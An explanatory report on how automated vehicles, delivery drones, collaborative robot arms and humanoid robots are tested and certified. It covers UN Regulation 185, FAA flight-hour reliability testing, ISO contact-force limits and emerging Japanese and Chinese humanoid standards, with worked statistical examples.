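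| Guidance on both UN rules | Possible vote in March 2027 |

Regulation No. 185 is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on July 30, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day.

The forum already plans to change both texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments. Some basic questions are still open. In May 2026, experts discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects.

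### What confirmatory testing is meant to confirm

The EU regulation requires an authority to run or watch a set of track tests, but the GTR appears to require none. The draft left confirmatory testing to each country, "at the option of the Contracting Party". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments adopted with the final text apply the detailed track-test provisions when such testing is "conducted or required". A country that adopts the GTR could therefore make track tests compulsory, leave them to its assessors, or rely on the maker's evidence.

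There is no fixed list of test scenarios. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which assessors would choose scenarios to suit the vehicle, its operational design domain (ODD) and the claims in its safety case, GlobalAutoRegs reported. Assessors could test the vehicle inside its ODD, at the edge or beyond it, and could use simulation instead of a track.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed limiting these tests to checking that the maker's own testing was accurate, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Tests on public roads would be an exception, because nobody can repeat them exactly. Under a companion proposal, also described by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor who finds a scenario missing could ask the maker for more test evidence, using a protocol they agree on.

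Suppose a maker reports 500 track runs, and an authority picks 20 at random and repeats them. The authority would have an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong result if 10% of the reported results were wrong, but only an 18% chance if 1% were. A check of this size is good at exposing careless or dishonest testing, but it can't show that the vehicle is safe. Repeating the maker's runs won't reveal a scenario it never tested, such as a pedestrian in the rain, so the assessor has to notice that gap in the safety case.

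### Pass marks or arguments

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

That choice makes sense because a fixed test covers only what its writers thought of, and an automated motorway truck and a campus shuttle need very different tests. Standard braking tests did not suit Waymo's cars, for example. A maker can also revise a safety case as new problems appear in service. Trade groups for the world's car makers and suppliers welcomed the approach because it leaves room for new designs.

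American car makers are less comfortable with it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) told NHTSA that it supported adopting the GTR but that much of the text did not fit American law. Under self-certification, a maker has to be able to tell from the standard whether its vehicle complies, so the requirements must be objective and the tests repeatable. The Alliance objected that:

- nobody has defined how well a "competent and careful" driver drives, or how a maker would prove that its system does as well
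- a flat ban on causing collisions ignores blocked sensors, other people's behaviour and the physics of stopping
- makers cannot know how many scenarios are "sufficient", so the testing might never end
- outside testers or witnesses may lack the technical capacity to judge an ADS across the full range of complex situations

It suggested that authorities could audit a maker's tests instead of running their own. It also argued that no country yet has the expertise to review safety cases in the depth the GTR calls for.

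The point about expertise is the most serious, because a safety case offers little assurance if the people who examine it can't find its flaws. Mutual recognition increases the risk. If one country's authority is lenient, a vehicle it approves under Regulation No. 185 can go on sale in the others. Switzerland asked in January whether the regulation's competence requirements would also apply to authorities that merely accept an approval. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

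But until researchers develop better measures, the Alliance's own alternative would rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure than careful driving. The Alliance's doubt about witnessed tests also applies to any objective track test, since neither can cover every complex situation. Agreeing on objective tests would not settle how strict they should be, either; the Alliance went to court over the US braking standard even though that standard is exact.

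Regulators can also combine fixed requirements with a safety argument. The EU regulation already does this, with a numerical limit for cut-ins, a compulsory set of tests, and a safety argument for everything else. Minimum requirements like these cannot prove that a vehicle is safe, but they give makers some certainty and stop a lenient authority from approving a vehicle on paperwork alone. The UN forum could add similar requirements in its next amendments, or countries could add them when they adopt the GTR.

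### The United States after the vote

NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, and on June 24 the United States voted for the GTR along with 11 other members, including China and the EU. Three countries abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The vote did not change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the treaty should now start its own process to adopt some or all of the text. A country that concludes it cannot do so has to tell WP.29 why in writing. By early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have proposed a rule based on the GTR.

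Some American officials disagree with the car makers. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the state and provincial officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the safety case and wanted NHTSA to go beyond the GTR. It asked for approval before deployment, independent third-party review, and public summaries of each safety case. The Alliance argued that NHTSA has no legal authority to approve vehicles in advance, so Congress might have to act first. It preferred to put the safety case in a separate regulation on documents and records, which NHTSA could enforce through audits.

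NHTSA's planned standards for "behavioral competencies" are closer to what the car makers want. But the Alliance complained that the GTR uses the same term without providing a way to measure these competencies, and quoted NHTSA's January 2025 admission that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". To write these standards, NHTSA would have to choose a test and a pass mark for each competency, which the UN drafters mostly avoided doing.

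## Delivery drones: flight hours as evidence of reliability

For small drones, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses test flights in place of much of the usual engineering analysis. This durability and reliability testing is almost the opposite of the new UN approach to driverless vehicles, which relies mostly on the maker's argument. The applicant flies a set number of hours across the conditions it wants approval for. Under the zero-failure rule, applied here to hours instead of runs, the drone may not crash, stray or go out of control even once.

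### Testing the whole aircraft

Aviation authorities normally certify an aircraft component by component. Engineers inspect, analyse or test each one and work out what happens if it fails. In its *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Matternet, Inc. M2* (2020), the FAA reasoned that drones are small and simple enough for tests of the complete aircraft, plus some design requirements, to achieve the same safety objective.

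Only drones that the FAA considers low-risk qualify. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) lists the limits. The drone must stay within 400 feet of the ground and away from open-air crowds and icing conditions. Its kinetic energy may not exceed 25,000 foot-pounds, about that of a 1.5-tonne car at 24 km/h. One pilot may control at most 20 aircraft.

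Some commenters wanted more analysis. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked for the same safety standards that apply to airliner systems. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, suggested a structured development process for critical software. In its *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Amazon Logistics, Inc. MK27-2 Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), the FAA rejected both requests because it expected successful flight tests to give enough confidence in the components.

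Flight hours are reasonable evidence of reliability for faults that appear at a fairly steady rate, such as failing motors. They are weaker evidence for a software error that needs a rare combination of events, because it could stay hidden through thousands of hours.

### What a 29-pound drone can do to a person

The Matternet M2 is a quadcopter for carrying medical supplies. It weighs up to 29 pounds (13.2 kg) and cruises at up to 39 knots (20.1 m/s), so its kinetic energy is

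½ × 13.2 × 20.1² ≈ 2,650 joules, or about 1,950 foot-pounds

That is 8% of the FAA's energy limit. A fall from 400 feet would add at most 11,600 foot-pounds, less in practice because of air resistance, so the M2 would still be under the limit. Amazon's MK27-2, at 89 pounds and 60 knots, has about seven times the M2's energy when cruising.

One category of the FAA's rule for small drones that fly over people limits the injury to less than a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds, according to Virginia Tech. A rigid 29-pound object reaches 11 foot-pounds at 3.4 mph, about walking pace. Real drones bend and break when they hit someone, so they transfer less energy than the rigid-object formula assumes. Virginia Tech's *Test methods for drones help put a crucial rule for safe flights* (2021) explains that this overestimate keeps most drones from qualifying by formula alone. But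 the M2's 1,950 foot-pounds is nearly 180 times the limit, and no plausible amount of bending would make it harmless, so its maker has to show that it rarely falls.

### From people on the ground to hours in the air

The FAA gives applicants its test method, but its published criteria for the MK27-2 don't include a number of flight hours, and the M2's total doesn't seem to be public either. Invented numbers can still illustrate the reasoning.

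Suppose a falling M2 hits anyone within an area of 4 square metres, and one person in ten is outdoors. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, each crash then hits 0.002 people on average, or one person in every 500 crashes. Because of the drone's energy, every hit counts as serious. If the regulator accepts one person hit per million flight hours, the drone may crash once in 2,000 hours. At a steady crash rate, showing this with 95% confidence takes three times as many hours without a crash:

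| Area | People per km² | Crashes for each person hit | Highest acceptable crash rate | Hours without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 50 | 50,000 | 1 in 20 hours | 60 |
| Suburb | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1 in 400 hours | 1,200 |
| City | 5,000 | 500 | 1 in 2,000 hours | 6,000 |

A larger drone would hit a larger area and might break through roofs, so people indoors would also be at risk. A very light drone would injure few of the people it hit, so its maker could justify far fewer flight hours.

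The number of flight hours the FAA requires depends on the operating environment that the applicant describes. A drone for spraying crops in the country needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. The FAA first planned to base the hours on the highest population density under the drone, but dropped the plan because density counts residents, who may not be where the drone flies. A route through a dense city may follow a park with few people in it, while an industrial district with hardly any residents can be crowded during working hours.

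This describes the risk better, but ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022) reports that the change made it difficult for applicants to draw up budgets and test plans. Researchers from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, followed several makers through the process for 23 months.

### Which failures count

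Four kinds of event fail the test:

- loss of flight, meaning that the drone cannot complete its flight as planned, including any collision
- loss of control, such as a spin
- loss of containment, when the drone strays noticeably from its path or area
- an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone

A drone that comes down outside a designated recovery zone fails, even if it uses a parachute. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, argued that a drone which detects a problem and lands somewhere safe should not fail, but the FAA disagreed. The strict rule makes the count more trustworthy, but it also means that a drone that senses a weak motor and lands in an empty field fails, while one that manages to fly home over houses passes. Makers can reduce this problem by designating more recovery zones along the route.

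The coalition also asked that one failure not automatically restart the count, provided the maker finds and fixes the cause. The FAA replied that no percentage of failures is acceptable, but it left the details to the method it agrees on with each applicant.

If the maker fixes the drone after a failure and keeps the old hours, some of them come from a design that no longer exists. If it restarts the count without fixing anything, it can keep trying until the drone passes. For example, a test might require 1,000 hours without a failure, to show that the drone fails less than once in 334 hours. A drone that fails exactly that often has only a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt, but if its maker restarted after every failure, it would pass after a total of about 6,300 hours on average. A regulator should therefore ask for the complete record of attempts and for a fix after each failure.

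### Three flights at each limit

The hours have to cover the limits of the conditions the applicant wants approved. ASTM's standard quotes the FAA's 2020 method and suggests a minimum number of flights for each condition:

| Condition | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|
| Weight | Three flights at 105% of maximum take-off weight |
| Temperature | Three flights at the limits |
| Wind | At least once at the full wind and gust limit |
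| Distance | Three flights at maximum radio range, for at least a minute each |
| Darkness | Three flights, if the drone will fly at night |
| Drones per pilot | One complete mission with the maximum number in the air together |

The crew also causes failures on purpose by switching off a motor, cutting the radio link during take-off and landing, blocking satellite navigation, and shutting down the control station. If one pilot will control several drones, the crew triggers faults in at least three at once. In these tests, the drone may abandon its mission, but it must stay under control and inside its area.

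NIST's bucket lanes for small drones measure how well a drone and its pilot perform a task together. The FAA wants to know whether the aircraft keeps working, and it requires a pilot of only average skill so that expert flying cannot hide problems with the aircraft.

The minimums allow a maker to fly nearly all its hours in mild weather with a normal load, then do only three flights at each limit. Three flights without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the drone succeeds more than 37% of the time in those conditions. The total hours are good evidence of reliability on ordinary days, but they show only that the drone can cope with a windy day near the weight limit, not how reliably it does so.

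### When the software changes

Makers must test at least three aircraft and keep the hardware and software configuration fixed throughout. These requirements are stricter than those of ASTM's ramp test for rescue robots, and need to be, because software controls most of a drone's flight.

EASA pointed out that requiring many hours of test flights discourages later design changes. The FAA answered that the normal rules for changing a certified aircraft apply, and that it was still developing procedures for changes to drones certified this way.

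As with driverless cars, a sensible compromise is to rerun only part of the test after an update. The rerun would include every limit test and induced failure that the change could affect, plus enough ordinary flight hours to catch obvious mistakes. Someone must still decide what the change could affect, which requires some of the component analysis that the FAA wanted to avoid.

### Test sites and what they provide

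The maker has to describe where the drone will fly, in what weather and radio conditions, and how it will stay inside the area. An open range with few people and little air traffic is the obvious choice, since a drone under test may crash.

Congress ordered the FAA to set up drone test sites in 2012, and the agency named the first six in December 2013. Universities, state agencies and an airport run them. The sites offer suitable airspace, tracking equipment, safety reviews, and staff who know how to plan a test and document it for the FAA. A small company new to aviation may need the staff's help more than the airspace. ASSURE found that most of the drone makers it followed were not aviation companies, and that those with an aviation background coped better.

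Flights at a site produce evidence for the FAA to assess, but they do not amount to approval, just as driving at one of the government's former proving grounds did not amount to approval for a car. Virginia Tech, which runs one of the sites, has developed a test that uses a crash dummy to measure how badly a drone injures a person it hits. The university says the results count only in combination with a declaration of compliance that the FAA has accepted.

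### Four years for the first certificate

Matternet applied for a type certificate for its M2 drone in May 2018, and announced on September 7, 2022 that the M2 had become the first non-military drone with an American type certificate (Matternet, 2022). The certificate approves only the aircraft's design. To run a delivery service, an operator also needs an air carrier certificate and permission for the flights. The control station and other ground equipment are not part of the certified design, although the FAA sets minimum specifications for them.

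Other parts of the process probably took longer than the flying. Three drones flying eight hours a day would complete 1,000 hours in six weeks. Early estimates put the whole process at 90 days, but after two and a half years ASSURE's researchers knew of only a few companies that had reached the main flight tests. Document reviews sometimes took more than three months, the FAA changed its templates during the process, and some makers could not obtain the detailed drawings it requested of parts they had bought from suppliers. Some applicants gave up. Although the FAA had set out to test whole aircraft instead of components, the process still required much of the paperwork of ordinary certification.

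### Part 108: the maker declares, the FAA accepts

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules meant to give drones that fly beyond their operators' sight a faster route to approval, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, makers would use industry standards to gain "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a certificate. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* adds that the maker would formally declare that its design meets standards the FAA recognises, including testing standards, and would be liable if it did not.

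This would move drones closer to the self-certification that applies to American cars. Flight tests would still supply evidence, but the maker would vouch for the result. A standard that required 1,000 clean hours and a log of every failed attempt would preserve most of the value of the present method with far less paperwork, but not if it let each maker choose its own hours.

The final requirements are not yet public. On July 10, 2026, the FAA sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still there on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

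### Europe starts from a target

European regulators usually grant approval for a particular drone operation. The operator assesses the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which places the operation in one of six levels. Each level has a target for how often the drone may go out of control. The target is no more than once in 1,000 flight hours at the third level and once in 10,000 at the fourth.

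EASA accepts flight tests as one way to show that a design is reliable enough. By the rule of three, the third level requires about 3,000 hours without a loss of control, and the fourth about 30,000. Twenty drones flying eight hours a day would take 19 days to log 3,000 hours and just over six months to log 30,000. At the higher levels, a maker has to rely more on design analysis because nobody can fly enough hours.

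An operator can also lower the level by reducing the risk, such as by choosing a route over fewer people. The American method now allows something similar, since the hours depend on the operating environment. The main advantage of the European method is that its targets are public, so an outsider can check whether the hours support the claim.

The two systems are not yet compatible. EASA asked the FAA how its aircraft-level tests would support recognition of American certificates abroad. The FAA said it was too early to comment, and declined to compare its criteria with SORA because SORA leads to permission for an operation rather than a type certificate.

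### From an empty range to a city

Flight hours on a remote range are most useful as evidence of reliability when the cause of failure is the same everywhere. Motors, batteries and propellers wear out in much the same way over desert and houses. Cities add some strain, such as gusts around tall buildings and more landings per hour, but a manufacturer can reproduce most of it by flying short trips in strong wind.

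Flight hours on a test range can be weak evidence that a drone can avoid other aircraft, because it may rarely meet any there. Suppose a drone comes close to a low-flying helicopter once every 500 hours on average over a city, but only once every 5,000 hours on the range. A 1,000-hour test on the range then has an 82% chance of including no such encounter, so a drone that cannot avoid other aircraft could still finish with a clean record.

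The FAA does not require the drone to detect and avoid other aircraft by itself. The pilot must be able to reroute it, and the maker has to test an automatic system for this only if it wants approval for one. Pilots' and helicopter groups objected that people in aircraft have trouble seeing drones. The FAA replied that collision risk can be reduced in several ways, and it relies partly on limits on where the drone may fly. This approach is acceptable for a few flights in quiet airspace but becomes harder to defend as flights increase, especially with one pilot watching 20 drones.

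Part 108 makes this gap more important. The proposal would, in some circumstances, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on that provision in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance, Ryan reported. A crew could test a drone's automatic avoidance by staging encounters on a range. Showing with 95% confidence that the drone avoids at least 99% of them would take 299 encounters without a failure, which is feasible if the other aircraft is also a drone.

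Tests of radio interference carry over only partly to a city. Deliberately cutting the radio link is a good test of what the drone does without it, and the drone should behave the same way in a city, but the test does not show how often the link will fail there. The FAA accepts that nobody can measure strong radio fields everywhere a drone may fly, so the maker must state in the flight manual what exposure, if any, it has tested. ASTM asks for a closer study if the drone will fly near power lines, broadcast towers or mobile phone equipment, which are common in cities.

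A jammer that blocks satellite navigation across a district may also leave one pilot with 20 aircraft in trouble at once. The formula for clean hours treats failures as independent, which these would not be, and ASTM's suggested minimum of three simultaneous faults is well short of 20.

### Two crashes in the rain

An accident at a test range shows another limit of counting flight hours. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon. Nobody was hurt. The FAA had approved the model for deliveries beyond the operator's sight about two months earlier, though by an exemption rather than a type certificate.

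The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes. According to its records, the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height above the ground, gave false readings in light rain. The software therefore registered a landing and cut power to the propellers in mid-air. A recent software update had made such readings more likely. An earlier Amazon model had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground, but the MK30 did not.

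Long flight hours are good at finding parts that wear out, but the motors and batteries had not worn out. Hours flown before the update could not reveal a weakness that the update introduced. Even after the update, the drones might have flown 1,000 hours in dry weather without trouble, and the formula would have given a failure rate below 1 in 334 hours. In rain, two failed at almost the same time. A failure rate averaged over all weather is misleading when the risk depends so heavily on one condition.

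One wet day at the range was enough to expose the fault, and no one was underneath the drone. After an update to a sensor or the software that reads it, a few flights in rain, dust and low sun may be more useful than hundreds of additional hours in good weather.

The Pendleton crashes involved neither other traffic nor radio interference, so they provide little evidence about those risks. A later accident is more relevant to avoidance. In October 2025, two MK30s on delivery flights struck a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. A test crew flying over open ground might not encounter a crane for months, but it could hire one and put it in the drone's path.

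## Robots that work beside people: contact tests, safety centres and humanoids

A robot arm that shares a workbench with people may touch them occasionally if the contact is gentle enough, whereas the maker of a delivery drone has to show that the drone will almost never hit anyone. Testers can measure how hard the arm hits, so contact tests are among the most exact tests of any robot. They are much less useful for humanoids, which may fall on someone when they stop.

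### How hard an arm may hit

Some robots slow down or stop as a person approaches. Others work within reach of people and limit the force of any contact, a method called power and force limiting. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that the limits depend on whether the contact traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, or pushes a part that is free to move away, such as an upper arm.

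The limits come from medical research. Researchers based them on either the point at which pressure starts to hurt or the onset of minor injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German accident insurers. The limits have moved from a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, to ISO 10218-2:2025, part of the main safety standard for industrial robots. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, reports that the figures cover 29 regions of the body and did not change in the move.

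Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that fit a robot into a particular workplace, according to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*. Contact limits belong in Part 2 because the danger depends on the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings as well as the arm. The American trade group RIA likewise warns in its 2018 report on test methods that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box".

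A contact test usually goes like this:

1. The integrator works out where the arm could hit or trap someone, and which part of the body it would reach.
2. The crew fixes a measuring device at that spot. A spring inside it is about as stiff as the body part, and a soft cover stands in for skin.
3. The robot runs its normal program, with its real gripper and load, and strikes the device.
4. The device records the force, and a thin sensor or film shows how the pressure was spread.
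5. The crew compares both with the limits for that body part.

Pressure matters because a sharp edge can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a broad pad. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) sets out the measurement methods and the properties of the measuring device. It covers professional use in industry and services but not consumer or medical robots, though testers may borrow its methods for those.

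### One strike on the back of a hand

Before measuring, an integrator can estimate the force with a formula:

F = v × √k / √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v is the robot's speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_R is the robot's mass at the point of contact, and m_H is the mass of the body part. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) uses the ISO limits for the back of the hand, which are 280 newtons (N) if the hand is free and 140 N if it is trapped. It sets k at 75,000 N/m and m_H at 5.6 kg, the average mass of a human arm.

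Suppose the moving parts of a robot arm weigh 30 kg. The standard counts half of that, so m_R is 15 kg. At 0.4 m/s, the force on a free hand is

0.4 × √75,000 / √(1/15 + 1/5.6) ≈ 221 N

A trapped hand cannot recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and the last term disappears. The chest has the same 140 N limit as a trapped hand but is a third as stiff, according to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

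| Contact | Limit | Estimated force at 0.4 m/s | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand, free | 280 N | 221 N | 0.51 m/s |
| Back of the hand, trapped | 140 N | 424 N | 0.13 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 245 N | 0.23 m/s |

This arm could work at 0.4 m/s in open space, but would have to slow to about a third of that wherever it might press a hand against the table. The estimate for a trapped hand is optimistic because the motors may keep pushing until the robot detects the contact, which is one reason to measure rather than rely on the calculation.

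The test set-up can change the measured force substantially. Rustler and colleagues had to put 30 mm of foam on their device because the robot's safety controller otherwise interrupted the experiment. They acknowledge that the foam lowered the measured force by about 20%. A strike of 170 N would then read as 136 N and seem to pass.

Contact tests need fewer runs than most of the tests described so far, because each run produces a measurement rather than just a pass or a failure. Ten strikes that all measure between 215 and 225 N are good evidence that the next will stay below 280 N, but only for the same place, speed, gripper and load. A robot that plans its own movements may hit people in places and at speeds that nobody measured.

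The limits are also approximate. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, describes newer experiments that distinguish the onset of pain from the most pain people will tolerate, and give statistical ranges instead of one worst-case figure. A robot that passes is unlikely to cause injury, but some people may still find the contact painful.

Integrators can hire a laboratory to do the work. The Danish Technological Institute, for example, measures the complete application and provides documentation for the technical file that supports CE marking, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law. The institute's report has no legal effect on its own, and whoever signs the declaration remains responsible for it.

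### Care robots and the Tsukuba centre

Another standard, ISO 13482, covers three main types of robots that help people outside factories: mobile servants that fetch and carry, devices that assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. These robots move around, so testers also need to know whether they stay upright, notice obstacles and stop in time.

The three abilities depend on one another. Suppose a servant robot has wheels 40 cm apart in its direction of travel and a centre of mass 50 cm above the floor. It will tip over on a slope of about 22 degrees, or if it brakes harder than 3.9 m/s². If lifting a heavy tray raises its centre of mass to 70 cm, those limits fall to 16 degrees and 2.8 m/s². A crew therefore has to test stability with the worst load.

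The robot may have to brake gently to stay upright, which lengthens its stopping distance. At 1 m/s, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s², it needs 63 cm to stop. Its sensors must detect a chair leg, a glass door or a person lying on the floor from further away than that. The crew therefore has to measure the stopping distance before it can judge whether the detection range is sufficient.

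ISO/TR 23482-1, a companion to ISO 13482, describes test methods. According to BSI's page on the document, manufacturers choose the tests and their settings based on their own risk assessments. They may also use other tests. Two robots certified under ISO 13482 may therefore have been tested with quite different obstacles, so a hospital should ask to see the test conditions as well as the certificate.

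Japan built the Robot Safety Center in Tsukuba to produce this kind of evidence. The centre grew out of a state-funded project to develop tests that any third party could use to assess a care robot, and the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) runs it. Engadget's *Robot Safety Center opens up in Japan* reported about eighteen tests at the opening, including obstacle detection, durability and resistance to electronic jamming. JARI's current list of tests includes vibration, artificial sunlight, floor friction, pressure mapping and electromagnetic interference.

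AIST, the national research institute that helped found the centre, reported in an early account of the project that seven robots had been certified. JARI now offers to plan tests and support makers through certification. A certification body can use a test report from Tsukuba as evidence, but the report has no legal effect of its own.

Buyers should also check what a certificate covers, since it may apply to only part of a robot. Panasonic (2019), for example, announced third-party certification of its mobility robots' safety control system, a central part of a safe robot that prevents collisions, monitors speed and detects sensor faults.

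### A mock tunnel in Fukushima

At the Fukushima Robot Test Field, crews put a whole robot into a realistic place and see whether it can do the job, whereas Tsukuba's tests mostly isolate one property at a time. The main site measures 1,000 by 500 metres and includes a mock industrial plant, a mock tunnel, and areas for drones and underwater robots, according to the organisation that promotes it. A runway for long flights is about 13 km away in the town of Namie.

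Four fire departments have held a joint drill at the field, an engineering firm has checked the performance of a high-speed tunnel inspection system there, and researchers have tried carrying blood for transfusion by drone. In fiscal 2021 the mock plant and tunnel also hosted the disaster contest of the World Robot Summit.

Such a result is most useful to a buyer whose site resembles the mock-up. A road authority that sees an inspection system find known defects in the mock tunnel learns something it could not learn from a vibration or friction test. But the result is harder to compare with results from elsewhere, because few other sites have the same tunnel. It also has no legal effect, and the authority still decides whether to let the system into a real tunnel.

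A mock-up is especially useful when there will be only one robot and one workplace. Engineers at a different centre, in Naraha, used one to test a long robot arm for the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. According to IRID (2026), the research body in charge, the arm's makers began building it in Britain in 2018 and sent it to Japan in July 2021. The mock-up covered only part of what the arm had to withstand. Engineers also tested the arm at a shipyard in Kobe and its camera under radiation at other sites.

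### A humanoid that falls when it stops

Nearly all machine safety relies on machines being harmless without power. When someone presses the emergency stop on an ordinary robot arm, switches cut the current and brakes hold the joints. A walking humanoid, however, stays up only because its software keeps adjusting its legs, so it falls if someone cuts the power mid-step. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, noted that most existing robot standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

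A falling robot can do far more harm than a blow from its arm. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules. The spring that represents the back of a hand stores only about 0.5 joules at the 280 N limit.

Engineers at Siemens tried to find exactly where existing safety methods stop working. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) set up a work cell, 3 metres by 1.5, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved one-inch cubes between two stations. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, detected anyone who reached in. A safety-rated controller then sent the robot a wireless command to stand still and keep its balance. The robot was also supposed to stand still if it lost the connection. It could move again only after a person reset the system.

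Engineers can calculate the reliability of everything up to that command. In the Siemens reference system that the study cites, the detection and decision stages together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid's response has no comparable figure, because its balancing software runs on a computer that is not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a certified safety level for the whole system.

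Testing alone cannot fill that gap. The highest safety level for machine controls allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a hundred robots running day and night.

A crew can still learn a lot by stopping the robot repeatedly at different points in its stride, with different loads and on different floors. Staying up through 2,995 such stops would show with 95% confidence that the robot falls in fewer than 1 in 1,000. At two minutes a stop, the test would take about 100 hours. This is probably the most useful physical test for a humanoid today, but 1 in 1,000 is a modest standard. In a workplace where people break the light beam and stop the robot 20 times a day, a robot that fell once in 1,000 stops would fall about every 50 days.

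The robot's stopping time matters too. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres in a second, more than the depth of the Siemens cell. If the robot needs a second to finish its step and settle, the light curtain has to be placed well back from it.

### ISO 25785-1 is still a draft

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for balancing robots with legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, and it appeared to be still unpublished in early December 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting. That points to publication around mid-2028.

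*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in October that humanoids would leave their safety cages within 18 months, and that Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X already had large pre-orders.

The draft covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. A separate second part will cover fitting robots into a workplace. For a humanoid in a home, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

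### China sets numbers before test methods

China has moved faster, announcing its first six national standards for humanoids in October 2026. They take effect on April 1, 2027. They are recommended, not mandatory, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). Five set technical requirements, and one covers platforms for testing in simulation.

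Some of the requirements have numbers, which Beijing Daily (2026) discussed with E Lei of the Beijing humanoid innovation centre, the lead drafter of the part on motion control:

| Ability | Requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|
| Walking near people | No faster than 0.5 m/s |
| Walking on flat ground with no load | Able to reach at least 1 m/s |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
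| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success |
| Moving heavy objects | 15 kg or more |
| Updating its sense of its own posture | At least 200 times a second |

E called these figures minimums, but a success rate means little without the number of attempts. A robot that grasps 18 of 20 objects scores 90%, but this shows with 95% confidence only that its true rate is above 72%. The test methods that could settle such details lag behind the requirements. Securities Times reported that drafting of seven national standards on physical and other test methods for humanoids began only on August 13, 2026.

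The speed limit near people is sensible but does not guarantee gentle contact. The formula for robot arms gives a force of about 297 N, slightly over the ISO limit, if a 60 kg humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s hits a free hand, and about 750 N if the hand is trapped. Padding would lower both forces, and the formula is only a rough guide for a walking robot. A contact test would still be worth doing.

Mandatory rules are at a much earlier stage. On December 2, China's industry ministry (MIIT) published plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design, and asked for comments by December 9 (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). These are proposals to write standards, so no humanoid has to meet them yet.

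### What the Chinese test centres certify

China has several places to test humanoids. A robotics institute in Shanghai tests robots for the CR certificate, a Chinese robot certification that several ministries launched in 2016. Tests of safety and electromagnetic compatibility are compulsory, and makers can add graded tests of reliability, information security, functional safety and intelligence, Xinhua reported in July 2026. In August 2026 the institute awarded a CR certificate to the national humanoid innovation centre in Shanghai and agreed to work on certifying more of the centre's robots. They also plan to develop standards together, so a buyer may want a second opinion from a laboratory with no such ties.

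A new centre in Hangzhou has 4,000 square metres of laboratories. Its staff test humanoids for interference in a chamber lined with absorbent material, and listen to the joints of four-legged robots for unusual noises. They plan another 1,000 square metres for testing how whole robots move. An official there told Hangzhou Daily that every report within the centre's accredited scope "has legal effect". That probably means others can rely on the report as an official record of a measurement, but the report is not an approval to sell the robot or use it among people.

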